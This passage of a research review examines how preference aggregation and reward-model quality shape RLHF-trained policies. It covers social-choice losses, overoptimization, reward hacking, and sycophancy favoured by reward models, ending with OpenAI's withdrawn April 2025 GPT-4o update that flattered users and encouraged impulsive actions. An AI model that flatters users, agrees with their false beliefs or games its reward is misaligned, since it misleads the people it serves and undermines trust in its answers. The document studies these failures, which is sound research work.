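An and colleagues tested their losses on synthetic votes over 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, each with its own freely adjustable score. When one alternative beat all the others by majority, the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to rank it first. The Kemeny loss always ranked it first, and a second loss, aimed at Copeland's rule, usually did so unless contests were close. This similarity is expected because, without its small regularization term, the second loss also becomes a count of contradicted votes, so it should lead to the Kemeny ranking rather than Copeland's. The paper proves that the learned scores imply a Copeland count, but not that this count matches the votes.

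The new losses could also make optimization more aggressive. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.04. The Kemeny loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a bare majority can produce a very large gap. At a fixed $\beta$, the policy would then almost always give the response the majority prefers. An and colleagues say they did not study how the losses interact with policy optimization.

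*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps several rewards instead of merging all the votes into one. A set of rewards is pairwise calibrated if the share of rewards that score one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. This use of an ensemble is different because each member is supposed to represent a distinct, coherent point of view, and each would train its own policy.

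The team trained up to eight rewards, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on four datasets with several ratings per pair. Two to four rewards were enough to match the vote shares better than a single reward that always predicts the majority's choice. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, for example, such a reward has a squared error of 0.16, while five rewards that split three to two have zero error. This baseline is weak, however, because a single Bradley–Terry reward can also express a 60% preference through the size of its score gap.

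Halpern and colleagues then used each reward to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, as a substitute for training separate policies. The rankings differed, so the rewards were not identical. But the experiment did not measure whether the top-ranked responses were good. A policy trained on one of these rewards can also overoptimize it.

Two studies went further and trained language models. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for its favorite color. In their simulated population, two out of five people prefer red, then green, then blue, and the other three prefer blue, then red, then green. As in the earlier five-voter example, blue is the majority's first choice but red has the highest Borda score. The team drew 2,048 comparisons from this population and trained one policy with ordinary RLHF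 and another with a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery.

The RLHF policy answered red almost every time, and the self-play policy answered blue. When the team removed green from the options, the RLHF policy switched to blue, although preferences between red and blue had not changed. When the votes formed a cycle, the self-play policy gave each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF policy converged on an arbitrary one.

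*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third rule, under which each response's probability should reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise votes do not determine that share exactly, but it cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate against any rival, because anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every rival. The rule therefore makes the probabilities proportional to these lowest win rates. In the five-person example, they are 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green.

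| Method | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, as trained | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |
| Self-play, as trained | nearly 0% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| Proportional rule, calculated | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Kim and colleagues prove that their rule satisfies a version of PO for policies. They measure proportionality by dividing each response's probability by the share of people who rank it first and taking the lowest ratio, where 1 would be perfect. No rule can guarantee both proportional shares and that the majority's favorite wins, so an extra parameter moves their rule gradually towards that favorite.

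The rule was tested on rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people, and then by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of simulated preferences. The table gives the win rate, followed by proportionality. The win rate is against a random choice for the movies and against the original model for the other tasks.

| Task | Proportional rule | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.60, 0.49 | RLHF: 0.78, 0 |
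| Favorite colors | 0.62, 0.09 | DPO: 0.86, 0.00 |
| Instructions, groups differing on expertise | 0.76, 0.14 | DPO: 0.77, 0.13 |
| Instructions, groups differing on style | 0.84, 0.50 | DPO: 0.85, 0.38 |

On the movie and color data, proportionality lowered the win rate considerably. On the instruction data, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the responses, the differences were much smaller. Kim and colleagues think noise in the classification hid part of the effect. The new rule was also harder to manipulate. On the movie data, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favorite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, and by less than 0.1 points under a version of the new rule.

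If 1% of raters rank a harmful response first, the proportional representation axiom requires the policy to produce that response some of the time, whereas ordinary RLHF or a maximal lottery could drop it completely.

These two studies show that the aggregation rule can determine what a trained model does, but not how the rule affects overoptimization. In the color experiments, the comparisons cover every permitted answer, so there are no unseen responses to which a reward could assign the wrong value. On the instruction data, Kim and colleagues report win rates after training rather than tracking a true reward as the KL divergence grows. A direct test would need several gold models that disagree, a true reward defined from all of them, and a separate policy trained under each aggregation rule to the same range of KL divergences.

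## Evidence from public reward models and a deployed chatbot

Many public reward models are trained on people's votes, so they can pick up the biases of human raters, which a proxy reward trained on a gold model's labels cannot.

### How often rewards favor agreeing with a mistake

Shapira and colleagues measured how public reward models score sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They used questions from SycophancyEval, a test set built on factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests an answer. In the others, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given and asks whether it is sure.

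For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar across question sets and reward models, and no lower for the larger reward models.

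These rewards were therefore higher for the correction on most prompts. But the closed-form policy depends on the reward for each prompt separately, so a reward that discourages sycophancy on average can still encourage it on a third of prompts.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They split the prompts by sign and ran best-of-$n$ with responses from a different language model. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose where the reward favored agreement and fell where it favored correction. The covariance identity guarantees this only for weak optimization, so the experiment could have come out differently. The result also suggests that the gap is not specific to the model that wrote the original responses.

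They also found that this second model was more sycophantic after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO) than before. This is weaker evidence, because they used an existing checkpoint and did not train one against the three reward models. Those reward models favored correction on most prompts, so their average gaps do not explain an overall increase in sycophancy.

The 30–40% figure has some uncertainties. The two instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would then appear to reward agreement. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one listed template the user suggests the correct answer, and one example asks for the assistant's favorite color.

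### From biased votes to a biased reward

A reward could favor agreement because the raters did, or because the reward model generalized badly from their votes. Shapira and colleagues connect votes to rewards with the bias statistic described earlier, which averages log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}{P_x(y_0\succ y_1)}\right].$$

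If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair, $B$ is 0.41. This equals the gap in mean reward when the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model. When they do not fit, Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\text{reward gap}\;\ge\;B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the fitted win rates for these pairs, and every actual and fitted win rate lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the last term is 0.22, so a 60% preference for agreement guarantees a reward gap of at least 0.18. With $\delta=0.01$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the last term is 2.0, so the same preference no longer guarantees a positive gap.

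Lopsided votes can give $B$ and the reward gap opposite signs. In a counterexample with four responses, $B$ is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07, because one pair, in which the agreeing response wins 98% of the time, dominates the average log-odds.

$B$ measures a bias toward whichever side the user takes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of the same debate. Balancing a dataset between political positions would not remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because raters find agreement kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. A shared misconception should have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that data from these raters produces more sycophantic rewards than data from independent raters, but they did not test this. They also did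 not calculate $B$ from the human votes behind the three reward models, so their experiment does not establish that the raters caused the measured gaps.

The agreement penalty they derive subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief, and it would work whatever the cause. The exact penalty differs from prompt to prompt, so it requires a lot of computation and may generalize poorly. They therefore also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, large enough to keep the average rate of sycophancy from rising.

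A single penalty can still leave some users worse off. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses are sycophantic on every prompt. Sycophantic responses get 1 more reward than other responses on half of the prompts and 1 less on the rest. At $\beta=2$ with no penalty, sycophancy rises to 45% on the first half and falls to 1.5% on the second. A penalty of 0.61 brings the average back to 10% but leaves the rate at about 20% on the first half and 0.4% on the second.

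Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. The penalty needs a detector of agreement, such as a language model acting as judge, a small classifier or a linear probe on the model's activations. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. It remains unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

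### Reward-model accuracy and the resulting policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs.

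For each combination, they calculated the ratio of the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy to that gained by optimizing the gold reward directly. The Spearman rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

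Accuracy would be enough if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed. Let $s$ be the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance, which is also the share of any proxy gain that is real. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation between accuracy and $s$ numerically, but it has a closed form:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{s}.$$

At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the proxy gain would be real. The real share would be 50% at 75% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. Some proxies in the experiments departed from this curve. With one gold model, strong optimization barely lowered the gold reward, while with another it lowered the gold reward for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy.

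Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to judge policies trained with different reward models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired the top-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the Llama model to prefer the top-scoring response. They deployed the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes, including comparisons with three unmodified models.

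The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the original model's was 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, although the differences were within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

A reward model's accuracy on a separate set of Chatbot Arena votes best predicted these ratings, with a Pearson correlation of up to about 0.8. Accuracy on the model's weakest prompt categories predicted the rating better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank 20 language models. The agreement between that ranking and the human one had almost no correlation with the final rating, so a reward model can get an overall ranking right and still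 train a poor policy.

With only nine policies, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues also chose the best of many measures after comparing them, which tends to exaggerate its correlation. Chatbot Arena users supplied both the test votes and the final ratings, so the correlation shows how well the measure predicts what those users like, not whether the policy is accurate or safe.

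Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. They tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

The benchmark was a much weaker predictor of performance under PPO, which Malik and colleagues tested with 17 reward models. It identified poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, or when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models then failed to improve the policy at all. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They advise applying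 the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model.

A newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences. Its scores reportedly correlate significantly better with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

### Why an accurate reward can be a poor teacher

A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward has low variance over the responses the policy currently produces. The time needed to raise any reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

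For example, a reward model might give scores of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 to the three responses that a policy usually produces, and −1 to responses that it almost never produces. The reward model may rank the responses perfectly, but the scores of the three usual responses are so close that they provide only a weak training signal. The variance of the scores also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for training another.

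In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with six reward models, using a seventh as the gold reward. Five of the six had learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and those of other models. The sixth ranked responses exactly as the gold model did but gave them scores that were closer together. The researchers normalized all the rewards to a common scale.

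After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with its accuracy on other models' responses. The correlation with a simple average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. Gold reward rose much more slowly with the sixth reward model, which was perfectly accurate, than with less accurate ones. The sixth model also largely explains the −0.28, because among the other five, accuracy on the policy's own responses rose with variance.

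In the first couple of passes, the best proxy raised the gold reward faster than direct training on the gold reward. But with longer training, proxies reached their limit sooner, and the gold reward could fall. More accurate reward models generally achieved a given gold reward with less KL divergence. Low variance mainly slows training, while low accuracy can push the policy in the wrong direction.

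Razin and colleagues also found that reward models did badly, and tended to cause reward hacking, if they were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on responses from the model they were optimizing. This may be because their reward models differed only in random label noise, which should affect all kinds of responses, while Razin and colleagues' reward models differed in which responses they were trained on.

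Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine which ranking errors matter during training. In a simple model where each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and there is no KL penalty, the logit of $y$ grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big).$$

In the earlier four-response example, the ordinary response A has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 2, while the harmful response D has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 8. The average reward is 1.01, so A's logit initially grows about 40 times faster than D's, despite D's higher reward. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses have a negligible effect on the policy over a limited training time. The probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as training time increases. A short training run may therefore not reach the harmful policy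 given by the closed-form solution.

Some errors in the proxy reward can help training. If a policy produces a mediocre response much more often than the best one, training can concentrate on the mediocre response and stall there. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. Lowering the mediocre response's proxy reward to −1 made the policy converge directly on the best response. If every voter shared the true reward, this change would violate Pareto optimality (PO), because everyone prefers the mediocre response to the bad ones that now have the same score.

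Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as the gold standard. They tested a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking error when all the worse responses score below the policy's current average. This version usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the Spearman correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version and was sometimes negative.

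A reward model can also choose correctly for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose a response. The two had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks: RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%, and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%. When the researchers used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

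Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. In one of their examples, a reward model correctly prefers a comforting response to a cold one, but only because the comforting response has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points instead of comforting the user. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasoning, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's, and the gap between the two models was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks.

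This comparison involves only two reward models, which differ in size and training as well as in reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' reasoning matched them. But Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give sound reasons as well as correct choices, and report that these models produced consistently better policies.

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Correlation of accuracy with policy quality |
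|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | best-of-n | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | up to about 0.8 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-n | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | reinforcement learning | −0.28 and −0.51 (Pearson) |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 per policy | reinforcement learning | below 0.4 (Spearman) |

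The studies use different reward models, benchmarks and measures of quality, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, both studies that tested best-of-n alongside PPO found that reward model accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results, as the theory suggests.

### What an axiom audit would miss

Checking a reward model for PO and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) on a fixed set of comparisons would be another accuracy test. The PO check would measure accuracy on the pairs where the raters were unanimous, and the PMC check would measure accuracy against the majority's choices wherever the axiom applies. A reward model that passed both checks would have perfect accuracy on those pairs, but its policy could still turn out badly for the reasons above.

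The audit would not detect scores that are too close together, as in the perfectly accurate reward model that Razin and colleagues built, which made optimization slow. It would give the same result for every policy, although the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that prefers bullet points would pass as long as the better responses in the dataset happened to have them. Feedback also covers only a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of evaluators, as Halpern and colleagues point out, so most of the responses that matter after optimization would be missing.

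Small numbers of raters also cause a problem for PO. Suppose 60% of a population prefers $a$ to $b$. Five randomly chosen raters will all choose $a$ about 8% of the time and all choose $b$ about 1% of the time. Some of the unanimous pairs in a dataset therefore reflect no consensus in the population, and a few reverse the majority preference. With one vote per pair, every pair is unanimous, so the PO check is the same as ordinary accuracy.

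### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The company explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the problem. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

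OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation as consistent with their account of how RLHF amplifies sycophancy. The new signal also resembles the case in their untested conjecture, because the person who rates a ChatGPT response is usually the one who wrote the prompt.

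Reweighting reward signals can reverse the direction of training. In a hypothetical example, 10% of the reference policy's responses are sycophantic. The primary signal scores them 1 lower than other responses, and the user signal scores them 2 higher. If the user signal has 20% of the weight, sycophantic responses have a net disadvantage of 0.4, and at $\beta=2$ their share falls to about 5%. If the user signal has 40% of the weight, sycophantic responses have a net advantage of 0.2, and their share rises from 10% to 14%.

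PO would not prevent this, even if one treated the reward signals as voters. A weighted sum with positive weights always satisfies PO, because if every signal scores one response higher than another, so does the sum. The problem arises when the signals disagree about which response is better, and PO does not constrain the ranking in those cases.

According to OpenAI, its offline evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user response, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were not an independent check on the new reward, because the tests and the reward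 both measured whether users liked the responses.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to earlier testing. It also planned to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the quantitative results look good.

The closest parallel from 2026 here is the collapse that Lai and colleagues describe. Most of them work at StepFun, a Chinese AI developer, but the collapse happened in a controlled training experiment, not a released product. It had the same warning sign, with the measure used for training improving while the policy got worse.

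The GPT-4o case shows that a harmful change to a widely used model can still get good results on user approval. It does not test the social choice axioms, because OpenAI did not report whether any of its rewards satisfied PO or PMC. It also does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because the same update changed how the model used memory and added newer data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. It did not publish the weights on the reward signals, the KL divergence or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' real preferences and how much from a reward model that exaggerated them.
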